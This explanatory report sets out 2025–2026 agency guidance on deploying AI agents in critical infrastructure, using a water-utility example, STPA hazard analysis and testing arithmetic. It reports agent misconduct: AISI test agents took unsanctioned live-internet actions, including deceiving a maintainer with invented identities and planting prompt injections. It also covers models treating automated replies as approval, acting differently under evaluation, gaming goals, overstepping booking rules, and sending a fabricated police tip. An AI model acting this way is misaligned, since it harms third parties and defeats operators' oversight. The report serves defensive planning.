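# Security guidance for agentic AI in critical infrastructure: planning for unexpected behaviour

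## The guidance and the systems it covers

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), to plan and take actions through other programs with little or no human direction at each step. Organisations that run power, water, health, transport and defence systems have begun to use agents, and since late 2025 government cyber security agencies have issued a series of documents on how to do so safely. The central one, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, was published on 1 May 2026. It concludes that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk over efficiency.

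The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, particularly people who design, develop, deploy or operate agents. Its 28 pages contain more than 100 recommendations, most of them grouped by stage of an agent's life, from design to operation. If a water company buys its agent from a vendor, most of its own work falls under deployment and operation. It can use the earlier groups as a list of questions for the vendor. In its release-day notice, CISA (2026) highlighted four kinds of advice: fitting agent risks into existing security frameworks, giving no agent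 broad or unrestricted access, layering defences, and continuing to model threats and monitor.

The guidance is not binding. ASD's ACSC and its partners "recommend" throughout, and in a disclaimer they describe the material as general, say it is not legal advice and decline liability for losses. They report no measurements and no tests of how far any recommended practice reduces harm, and they concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They apply established cyber security practice to agents, reasoning that an AI system is still software running on computers and networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web edition from July, has the same core advice in slightly firmer words. It recommends that organisations adopt agents "cautiously", where the May text had "with security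 in mind".

### The parts of an agent

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors describe an agent as an LLM with external tools, external data sources, memory and a planning workflow. The designer also gives it a goal, a trigger that starts it, and permissions.

Suppose a water utility uses an agent to process fault reports. A field worker emails that the second pump at a booster station is vibrating and has tripped twice overnight. This email is the trigger. The software around the model passes it the text along with standing instructions that state the goal: write a draft work order for every fault report. The model then produces a short plan to identify the pump, look up its history, check the manual and write the draft.

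First, the model outputs a request to search the utility's register of equipment. The model cannot run the search itself, so the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. Here the search function is a tool, and the register and the manual are data sources. The model also receives notes that the system keeps from one task to the next, called memory, which show that a crew replaced a bearing on the same pump in March. After a few such rounds, the model writes the order and calls a second tool, which saves it as a draft in the maintenance system. The permissions on the agent's account determine what each tool will do for it. This agent can read the register and save drafts, but it cannot issue an order or send a command to the pump. A supervisor reads the draft, corrects it and issues it.

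A chatbot with the same model could write the same work order, but a person would have to copy it into the maintenance system and could notice a mistake while doing so. The agent's tools let it enter the work order directly, without that human check.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model reads, such as an email or a web page. In this example, an attacker could send a forged fault report with an instruction in white text at the bottom to mark every open work order as complete. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Under this rule, the agent would have no permission to close orders, so the attack would fail even if the model followed the instruction. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that separates a program from other systems and networks. The utility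 might run the agent in one during trials, with a copy of the register instead of the live one.

### Office IT and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and services whose failure would endanger public health, safety, the economy or national security. Governments draw up their own lists of sectors, and most include energy, water, health care, transport and communications.

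An organisation in one of these sectors runs ordinary office IT, such as email, billing, payroll and the maintenance system in the example. It usually also runs operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and railway signals. An error in office IT mostly damages information. That can be expensive, and in a hospital dangerous, but staff can often restore a database from a backup.

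An OT command controls physical equipment. If software shuts a large valve too fast, the pressure surge can burst a water main. If it closes a breaker on a line that a crew is repairing, the current can kill them. If it stops the wrong pumps, a district and any hospital on the same main lose their water. Restoring a backup cannot undo any of this, and the physical process continues while people work out what happened.

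The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners covers AI agents in IT environments. It opens with the claim that agents increasingly operate and support mission-critical capabilities in critical infrastructure and defence, but gives no figures. For the governance of AI in OT, it refers readers to the December 2025 principles. An operator deciding whether an agent may adjust a pump will find little in the May guidance beyond the general advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

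The two kinds of system are also less separate than the definitions suggest. If the draft work order from the earlier example names the first pump instead of the second, and the supervisor misses the error, a crew may shut down the healthy pump and leave the station with no working pump. The agent has no connection to OT, but its error gets there through people acting on a plausible document. An operator who classes an agent as office software therefore still has to consider what staff will do with its output.

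### Five groups of risk

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors sort the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: an agent holds more access than its task needs, and anyone who hijacks or tricks it gains the use of that access.
- Design and configuration: insecure choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only when the system starts, leave openings for later.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, misreads an instruction, or follows an attacker's.
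- Structure: agents, tools and data sources depend on one another, so a fault in one can spread to the rest.
- Accountability: long chains of automated decisions and unwieldy logs make it hard to establish what caused an action and who answers for it.

The agencies illustrate each group with a hypothetical scenario. The scenarios involve procurement approvals, customer support tickets, software patches, agents that keep handing tasks to each other, and payments or record updates that go wrong. None is set in a plant or a control room, so readers from a power company have to work out how the scenarios apply to their own systems. At the water utility, for example, a second agent that schedules crews directly from the drafts would add structural risk, because it would treat a wrong pump number as correct.

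The five groups overlap considerably. In the behaviour scenario, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The agencies explain that the agent's permissions allowed the deletion even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group. This is as much a privilege failure as a behavioural one, and narrowing the agent's permissions seems the natural remedy. The groups work better as a checklist before deployment than as a way to diagnose an incident.

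### The documents before and after

The May 2026 guidance is the second in a sequence of four advisory documents. Nine agencies published the first, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025 for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in operational technology (OT) generally, while the May guidance covers agents in IT.

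The third came from the United States alone. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions, from preparation to reporting. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, which in practice means AI developers. The practices "may also apply to deployers", so utilities are at best a secondary audience. The full title uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The new term does not refer to a new class of system.

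The May guidance came out more than five months before the October practices, with the same purpose and a broader audience, so National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* is wrong to present the October practices as the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. The October document does add a definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. NIST, NSA and CISA give the unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators (devices that move parts such as valves and switches) as one example. They count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so they do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident.

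In the May guidance, by contrast, prompt injection appears among the behaviour risks. The narrower definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a model departed from its task by itself, but it is less useful to an infrastructure operator. If an agent opens the wrong valve, the street floods whether or not somebody planted the instruction, and the operator may not find out for days whether somebody did. For planning, "unexpected behaviour" has to include any action the operator did not intend, whether it comes from the agent, an ambiguous instruction or an attacker.

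The fourth document, also from October 2026, concerns tokens, the small units of text by which AI services measure and charge for use. An agent that has used up its token quota stops working. Canada's centre published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* with all its co-authors from May except the NSA. The guidance is for any organisation that pays for AI by usage. *How to Manage SI Tokens* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agencies want critical infrastructure operators to identify the essential functions that depend on AI and to plan for times when less of it is available. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* mentions manual fallbacks among the recommendations.

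### Resilience, reversibility and containment

The May 2026 guidance does not define its three priorities. Under the heading of resilience, ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend containment mechanisms and a way to roll an agent back to an earlier version, which blurs the distinction between the three. A system can have one of these properties and lack another.

Resilience is the ability of a service to continue, perhaps at a reduced level, when the agent fails or someone switches it off. The water utility is resilient if a dispatcher can take fault reports by telephone and write the work orders by hand. That depends more on the organisation than on the software, because someone on shift must still know how to write an order.

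Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo an action, with what resources and within what time. A supervisor can delete a bad draft in seconds. Once the utility has issued the order, it can cancel by phone until the crew starts work. After the crew has drained a tank, the utility can refill it but cannot recover the lost water or undo the hours without supply.

Containment limits what an agent can reach, do or damage, whatever it tries to do. The utility's agent can only save drafts in one folder, so it cannot carry out the forged report's instruction to close every open order. This protection works even if the model does not recognise the attack, which is why it suits planning for unexpected behaviour.

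An operator can meet one priority without meeting another. An agent that can only open a single drain valve is tightly contained, but nobody can reverse what it does with that valve. A utility might keep a restorable copy of every record but have no one left who can run the maintenance desk without the agent. The priorities can also conflict. A rule that shuts the agent down at the first odd action is good containment, but if the service has come to depend on the agent, each false alarm causes an outage. The agencies rank all three priorities above efficiency, but they do not rank them against each other or indicate how much efficiency an operator should be willing to lose.

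## Why operators should assume unexpected behaviour

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. The assumption works as a design rule, under which an operator supposes that the agent does the wrong thing and checks whether the result is still tolerable. ASD's ACSC and its partners do not predict that every agent will misbehave, and they do not say how likely misbehaviour is.

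At the water utility from the earlier example, an engineer who follows this rule assumes the agent will confuse two pumps and traces what happens next, rather than starting with an estimate of how often it will happen. The wrong pump number goes into a draft, and a supervisor with the equipment register open has a fair chance of spotting it. If the utility then lets the agent issue orders at night, when no supervisor is on shift, the same confusion sends a crew to shut down the healthy pump. The design no longer passes, even though the agent is as reliable as before.

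Operators should plan for an agent to do anything its tools and permissions allow, in any order. This limits what they have to consider, because an agent that can only read a register and save drafts cannot open a valve. An ordinary risk assessment multiplies the likelihood of an event by the harm it would do. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the likelihood for agents, so operators should focus on the harm, which they can reduce.

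### Older versions of the same rule

Security teams have long followed a rule called "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside the network. They still patch software and filter email, but they also divide the network so that a password stolen from the billing office does not give access to the control room's systems. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, applies this reasoning to AI. Its premise is that "incidents are inevitable", because AI systems can change their behaviour in operation and organisations cannot identify every risk beforehand. It therefore calls for more investment in detecting incidents and limiting their damage, alongside prevention.

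Engineers design for component failure in a similar way. Grid operators commonly run a transmission network so that it stays within safe limits after the loss of any single line or generator. They do this without predicting that a particular line will fail. Likewise, a booster station has a second pump in case the first one fails.

Broken pumps and intruders are both imperfect comparisons for an agent. A broken pump usually stops and doesn't affect the spare next to it, but an agent that goes wrong may keep working, with valid credentials and output that looks normal. A second agent built on the same model may make the same mistake on the same input, so duplicating an agent adds less safety than duplicating a pump. The intruder comparison better shows the range of bad actions an agent could take, although an intruder has to break in, while the utility gives the agent its access.

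NIST, the NSA and CISA use stronger wording for developers who train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review, their October 2026 practices tell these developers to build controls in the expectation that agents will "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The May guidance, which has a broader audience, uses the word "may" instead.

### How agents come to do the unexpected

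An operator can give an agent only a goal in words or numbers, not the intention behind it. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require reboots, which count as downtime. Its score improves, but the system becomes easier to attack. Neither an attacker nor a malfunction is involved. The same could happen at a utility that scores its agent on the number of open fault reports. The agent could lower the number by merging reports that look alike, even though one might concern a different leak.

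Other failures begin with an ambiguous instruction. A supervisor types "clear the north district backlog by Friday", meaning that the agent should schedule the jobs, but the agent marks them all as complete. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend configuring agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This helps when the agent's output reflects the uncertainty, but often it will not, because developers typically train LLMs to produce answers that people rate highly, which is different from training them to identify questions they can't answer reliably.

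Agents may also behave differently under evaluation. The agencies attribute this to designers optimising agents for good results on key tests, which can teach agents to adapt their behaviour to the situation. If the utility tests its agent on a register where every pump has "TEST" in its name, careful behaviour there is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the live register. An agent can also mistake a live system for a test. In one of the 2026 cases in which agents reached real systems from a test environment, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

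Tools that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. Suppose the utility lets its agent send email to ask field workers for missing details. The agent can now save a draft order, look up the crew leader's address and send him the draft. If the crew leader mistakes it for an issued order, the draft has bypassed the supervisor's check, even though the agent used every tool within its permissions. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors warn that such unplanned sequences can turn a minor error into a major operational problem.

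Finally, attackers can manipulate an agent, for example by prompt injection. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two conventional software flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have given a skilled attacker control of the systems that the agent could reach in that session. This figure comes from one carefully built attack on one product, so it is not a general success rate. The case shows that a reviewer who assesses each flaw separately can miss attacks that the agent makes possible.

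### Control incidents and near misses

The October 2026 practices define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. These limits, which can be implicit, define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The practices define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

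An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (2026) explains. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection and those of a backdoored model, which someone has secretly altered to misbehave when triggered.

The agencies' reason concerns the source of the trouble. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. Investigators of a control incident need to examine the agent's training, while those handling a cybersecurity incident need to find out who planted an instruction and how it got in. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a similar split in its general guidance on incident response, with one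 part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Suppose the utility's agent tries to mark forty open orders as complete. If it has permission and does so because its goal is to keep the backlog short, the utility has had a control incident, provided that forty orders count as significant. If the agent's account lacks permission and the attempt fails, the event is probably a near miss. If the agent was following instructions written in white text in an email, the event is neither a control incident nor a near miss, however much damage it causes. If a supervisor wrote "clear the backlog", it is unclear from the definitions whether she instructed the agent to mark the orders as complete.

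A utility has to plan for all of these causes, because a measure against one does not address the others. A filter that screens incoming email for hidden instructions won't stop an agent from gaming its backlog target, and a vendor could train that behaviour out of the model without making it harder to trick. Removing the agent's permission to close orders works in all of these cases.

An action that one agent takes without instruction can also be a prompt injection against another. In UK tests in July 2026, an agent planted malicious instructions, without being told to, where other automated AI systems might read and execute them. If one of those systems had belonged to a utility, the same text would have been a control incident for the tester and a cyber attack on the utility. A utility has good reason to agree with the co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, who writes in TechRadar's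 *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the exclusion of prompt injection is a blind spot for organisations that agents may harm.

### What the UK tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, ran those tests between 25 and 28 July 2026. It ran one cyber security evaluation 122 times across seven models to compare an existing mock network with a new one. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents in such tests get a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and work on it alone over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models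 could do without them.

In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, while the other five models took none. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to persuade its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and mentions no known real-world harm.

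The agents had no instructions to deceive anyone, and none about what they must not do on the internet. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI thinks this lack of restrictions may have contributed to their behaviour, along with four other factors. AISI is also unsure how far the behaviour reflected a belief that they were still inside a fictional exercise. The runs are good evidence that agents can go well beyond a task when nobody has set explicit limits, but weaker evidence about agents that have them.

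AISI partly filled that gap with simulations reported in September 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off but with no live systems in reach. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something different. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Completing such an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try, so part of the difference may come from weaker models starting attacks that they did not finish.

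AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

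AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. The model may have detected signs that its environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model might act more carefully if it treats the situation as a test, or less carefully if it treats nothing in it as real.

### How far the tests resemble work at a utility

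None of these percentages applies to the utility's agent, which writes work orders with a handful of tools. AISI gave its agents hacking challenges, removed filters that a commercial product would have and, in July, connected the agents to the open internet. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the year's incidents were a publicity stunt for powerful models. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* says this charge is harder to make against a government tester, and AISI does not sell models.

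The missing filters matter less for a utility than they might seem to, because cyber classifiers are built to block hacking. They may not detect an agent that disables updates to protect its uptime score or marks forty orders as complete. The general pattern from the tests still carries over: an agent meets an obstacle and uses whatever access it has to get round it, and written limits reduce this behaviour without reliably ending it.

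On 11 August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a similar case, reported by ABC News, in which a user wanted an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant got the result the user had asked for, but without explicit approval it changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, again without explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The directorate cites the case as an example of the specification gaming it had warned about in May.

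Unlike AISI's tests, the gym case has a realistic setting but provides no failure rate, because it is a single press report with no count of the errands that other assistants ran without trouble. It supports the claim that such things happen in ordinary use, but it can't show how often. It also shows that an agent can harm people who have no connection with it. A water company that never buys an agent may still have customers whose assistants use its website.

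The AI Security Institute (AISI) responded to its own incident mostly with containment. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it had tightened control over internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that these changes allowed most evaluation work to resume. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* warned organisations not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards when testing agents. It does not cover agents in live operation, but the reasoning applies to them at least as strongly, because their mistakes affect real customers.

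### Why testing cannot remove the assumption

A utility could try to escape the assumption by testing its agent until it is confident. Some arithmetic shows how far that gets it.

Suppose each run fails independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate is compatible with a clean record if it would produce one at least 5% of the time. The highest compatible rate therefore satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The results below assume that the utility's agent handles 200 fault reports a day, or 73,000 a year.

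| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures this would mean at 200 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 22 a year |
| 219,000 | about 0.0014% | 1 a year |

These figures are upper bounds. After 1,000 clean runs the true rate may be far below 0.3%, or even zero, but the test has not established that. Showing an average of less than one failure a year takes three years' worth of clean runs at any daily volume, which is about 219,000 runs for this agent. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 346,000.

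Whether 0.6 failures a day is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure can cause. If the worst result is a bad draft that a supervisor deletes, the utility loses a few minutes, but the same failure rate is alarming if the agent can issue orders or operate equipment. A thousand clean runs may therefore be enough testing for a well-contained agent but not for one with wide powers.

The calculation also overstates the agent's reliability because, among other conditions that do not hold, it assumes that runs are independent. Every run uses the same model, so if one type of report triggers a flaw, the flaw will appear whenever that type arrives. A thousand runs on fifty types of report may therefore amount to little more than fifty trials. Memory can also link runs. In AISI's July tests, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used.

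The test cases must also be a fair sample of the real work. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes of wording and only partly capture real conditions. Agents that behave differently under test make the sample less representative. An attacker makes it useless, because he keeps trying until he finds a wording that works and then uses it every time. Measured rates of unexpected behaviour also differ enormously between settings. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorised access to outside organisations in 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. The comparison is rough because the two counted different things under different conditions, but it gives an idea of how badly a rate from one setting could mislead in another.

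The agent must also stay the same throughout the utility's 219,000 runs, which would take three years. No utility will keep one model unchanged for that long. Vendors replace models, and operators add tools and edit instructions. Each change makes the old record a less reliable guide to the agent's behaviour, and the utility can rarely tell by how much. GPT-5.5, for example, completed no attacks in AISI's simulations. An operator who had relied on that record would have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra even more.

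Someone also has to notice each failure, a condition that is easy to overlook. According to the TechRadar article, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police and that this went undetected for 72 days, during which the run would have appeared free of failures.

Testing is still worthwhile. A few hundred runs will expose any failure that happens one time in fifty, and the May guidance recommends many ways to make tests harder and more varied. AISI found that information from earlier incidents helps it test for similar behaviour, but it says that how to detect entirely new kinds of failure is an open technical question. Those new kinds of failure are the reason to keep assuming unexpected behaviour after testing ends.

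### People and ordinary software also fail

A sceptical utility manager could object that all of this also applies to her existing software and staff. Conventional software has bugs that surface after years. Dispatchers confuse pumps too, especially at the end of a night shift, and an agent that checks the register every time may do so less often. Suppose that tired staff put the wrong pump number on 1% of orders and an agent on 0.2%. Keeping the agent out for safety would then mean five times as many of these errors. The May guidance doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare agents with any existing process. It does suggest that organisations consider alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, but it gives no error rates for any of these options.

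The objection succeeds against one use of the assumption, as a reason to refuse agents. A plan that tolerates a wrong action by the agent may be safer than a current process that depends on a dispatcher never being tired. The objection is even stronger against the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because the largest safety gains might come in work where human error now does serious harm.

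The objection is much weaker against the design rule itself. Utilities already plan for human error and software faults by limiting what each account can do, requiring a second signature on dangerous work and fitting equipment with physical stops. The manager's argument is a reason to apply the same precautions to agents rather than exempt them.

Agents also differ from staff and older software in ways that an average error rate does not show. Conventional software usually repeats its result when the input and settings are the same, so if it passes a test today, it will probably pass tomorrow. An agent may act differently on an identical prompt. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that this makes incidents hard to reproduce. Errors by staff tend to be scattered, since one dispatcher's mistakes do not affect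 a colleague in another district. But if every district uses the same agent, one flaw can produce the same wrong order in all of them almost at once, so the worst failures can be more severe even if there are fewer errors on average.

The manager can test part of her claim with a simple trial. For a few months, the agent writes drafts alongside the staff, nobody acts on its drafts, and a reviewer marks both sets without knowing who wrote each draft. A thousand orders would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.2% with reasonable confidence. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss an error that happens once in 100,000 orders and floods a street, so she has to rely on the limits around the agent to protect against it.

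## Choosing tasks and extending autonomy in stages

The tasks an operator gives an agent largely determine what the agent can get wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest looking first at simpler ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping it.

Suppose the water utility wants an agent to schedule pump maintenance. Most of its booster stations have two pumps. A planner currently picks a date and crew for each work order and books the hours when the pump will be out of service. Some of this work doesn't need an agent. The maintenance system can book a routine service after a fixed number of running hours, and the utility could stop any inspections that only repeat what vibration sensors already record.

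An agent is more useful when a crew calls in sick or a supplier emails that a bearing will be a week late, because fixed rules handle unforeseen messages badly. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, make a similar case for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. They favour giving an agent one narrow job, because developers struggle to write precise safety requirements for one with a wide scope.

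### What counts as low risk

The low-risk rule is hard to reconcile with the May guidance's opening claim that agents already support mission-critical work. It is also hard to square with the agencies' later advice to obtain human approval before any high-impact action, and both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. An organisation that kept strictly to low-risk tasks would rarely need these safeguards. The conclusion is less strict, advising organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later take on riskier ones. By July 2026 the Australian directorate was recommending that organisations start with "lower-risk" uses and widen autonomy as confidence and assurance mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

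Part of the tension disappears if the approval advice is meant as a backstop. A low-risk task can include an occasional high-impact step, such as deleting a record, and the agencies ask designers to stop agents from moving into riskier work on their own. Read literally, the rule would still require operators to withdraw agents that already do mission-critical work, but the agencies never say so explicitly. The most workable reading is that the rule applies to new deployments, while existing agents in critical roles need the high-impact controls immediately.

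A harder problem is that the agencies do not define a low-risk task. They recommend classifying single actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but harmless actions can add up to a dangerous task. For example, a scheduling agent only makes calendar entries, which anyone can delete. But if it books maintenance on both pumps at a station for the same morning, two crews will shut them down and the district will lose pressure, even though either booking alone would have been fine. The utility therefore has to examine the station, the crews and the control room, as well as the agent, to determine whether the task is low-risk.

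### System-Theoretic Process Analysis in four steps

For this kind of examination, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In one example, from the car ferries of Washington state, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars.

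In the first step, analysts name the losses that the people affected want to avoid, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The utility's losses include injury and an interrupted water supply. One hazard is that a booster station cannot hold minimum pressure in its district. The analysts leave the agent and the pumps out of this description because naming a cause so early would steer them away from other causes. They then reverse the hazard to get a first constraint, which is that the station must always be able to hold minimum pressure.

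The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The maintenance manager sets the agent's goals, the agent books outages and assigns crews, and the crews isolate the pumps by disconnecting them from power and pipework. The control room starts and stops the pumps and sees their live state. Crews report finished jobs to the maintenance system, often at the end of a shift. The diagram already shows a flaw, which is that the agent decides which pumps leave service but can see only the calendar, not the pumps' live state.

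In the third step, analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. For the command "book a pump out of service", they could look like this:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the station | How it leads to low pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent books no repair for pump 1 after repeated trips | Pump 1 fails later, while pump 2 is out |
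| Wrongly given | The agent books pump 2 out while pump 1 is out | No pump remains |
| Mistimed or out of order | The agent starts pump 2's overhaul before pump 1 is back | No pump remains for the hours that overlap |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent ends pump 1's booking while the pump is still in pieces, or extends it into a heatwave | Staff count on a pump that cannot run, or one pump has to meet a demand that needs two |

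Each entry needs a context, since booking pump 2 out is harmless on most days. The context must be the true state of the station, even if the agent's records differ. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four kinds cover every possibility. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning software, has a six-item checklist that covers much the same possibilities with finer distinctions.

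The fourth step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action. The agent might book pump 2 out while pump 1 is out for several reasons:

- The manager has told it to reduce crew travel, so it groups all the work at one station on one day.
- Pump 1's repair has overrun, but the calendar still shows the planned finish.
- A crew took pump 1 out in an emergency at night, and nobody entered the job.
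- An attacker has sent a forged message that pump 1 is running again.

Only the last cause involves an attacker. To cover it, analysts also ask at each point how an adversary could produce the same false information or bad decision. STPA-Sec, the security extension that the agencies also recommend, likewise starts from losses. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) contrasts this with the red teaming of generative AI, in which testers play the attacker. SEI researchers found that such exercises focus too narrowly on the model and are not connected to real-world harm.

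The analysts never estimate how likely the agent is to make the mistake. STPA is a worst-case method, so it suits the assumption of unexpected behaviour, but it produces a long list without showing which items to fund first. Analysts can rank the items by the losses they lead to, but they need other evidence to judge how often each will occur.

### The constraint that prevents a double outage

A rule that only forbids the unsafe action of booking one pump out while the other is out is too weak, given the causes from step four. Suppose the agent books pump 1 out from Tuesday to Thursday and pump 2 out for Friday. The calendar accepts the bookings because they don't overlap. But a bearing arrives late, so pump 1 is still in pieces on Friday morning when a second crew arrives to isolate pump 2.

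Whether a pump can safely be taken out of service also depends on demand. Suppose either pump alone delivers 60 litres a second and the two together deliver 100. If demand peaks at 45, either pump can safely be out, but if a heatwave raises the peak to 80, the station needs both. A better constraint is therefore that no pump may leave service unless the remaining pumps can meet forecast peak demand until the work ends, and the control room has confirmed that those pumps are available.

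The utility has to apply this constraint twice, and neither check relies on the language model. When the agent submits a booking, the booking system compares remaining capacity with forecast demand and rejects the booking if capacity falls short. Just before isolating the pump, the crew calls the control room, because the first check may have used information that is now days old.

This exercise can also change the earlier decision about whether to use an agent. Once the utility has written down the capacity rule, a conventional program may be able to do most of the scheduling. The agent could then only read messages and suggest changes to the program's inputs, which leaves fewer ways for it to go wrong.

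### Agents that fail together

A larger utility might divide the scheduling among a planning agent, a retrieval agent that looks up information and an execution agent that makes the bookings. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors describe how three such agents could fail together. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes the agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear subtasks to one another. The extra traffic strains the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then invent outputs, which the others accept as true. While the system is degraded, an agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends back harmful instructions, compromises another agent and gains access to sensitive data.

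In the pump example, the retrieval agent's request to the maintenance system might time out under the load. The agent then returns last week's status for pump 1, "in service", without a date. The planning agent builds a sensible schedule from that status, and the execution agent books it exactly as planned.

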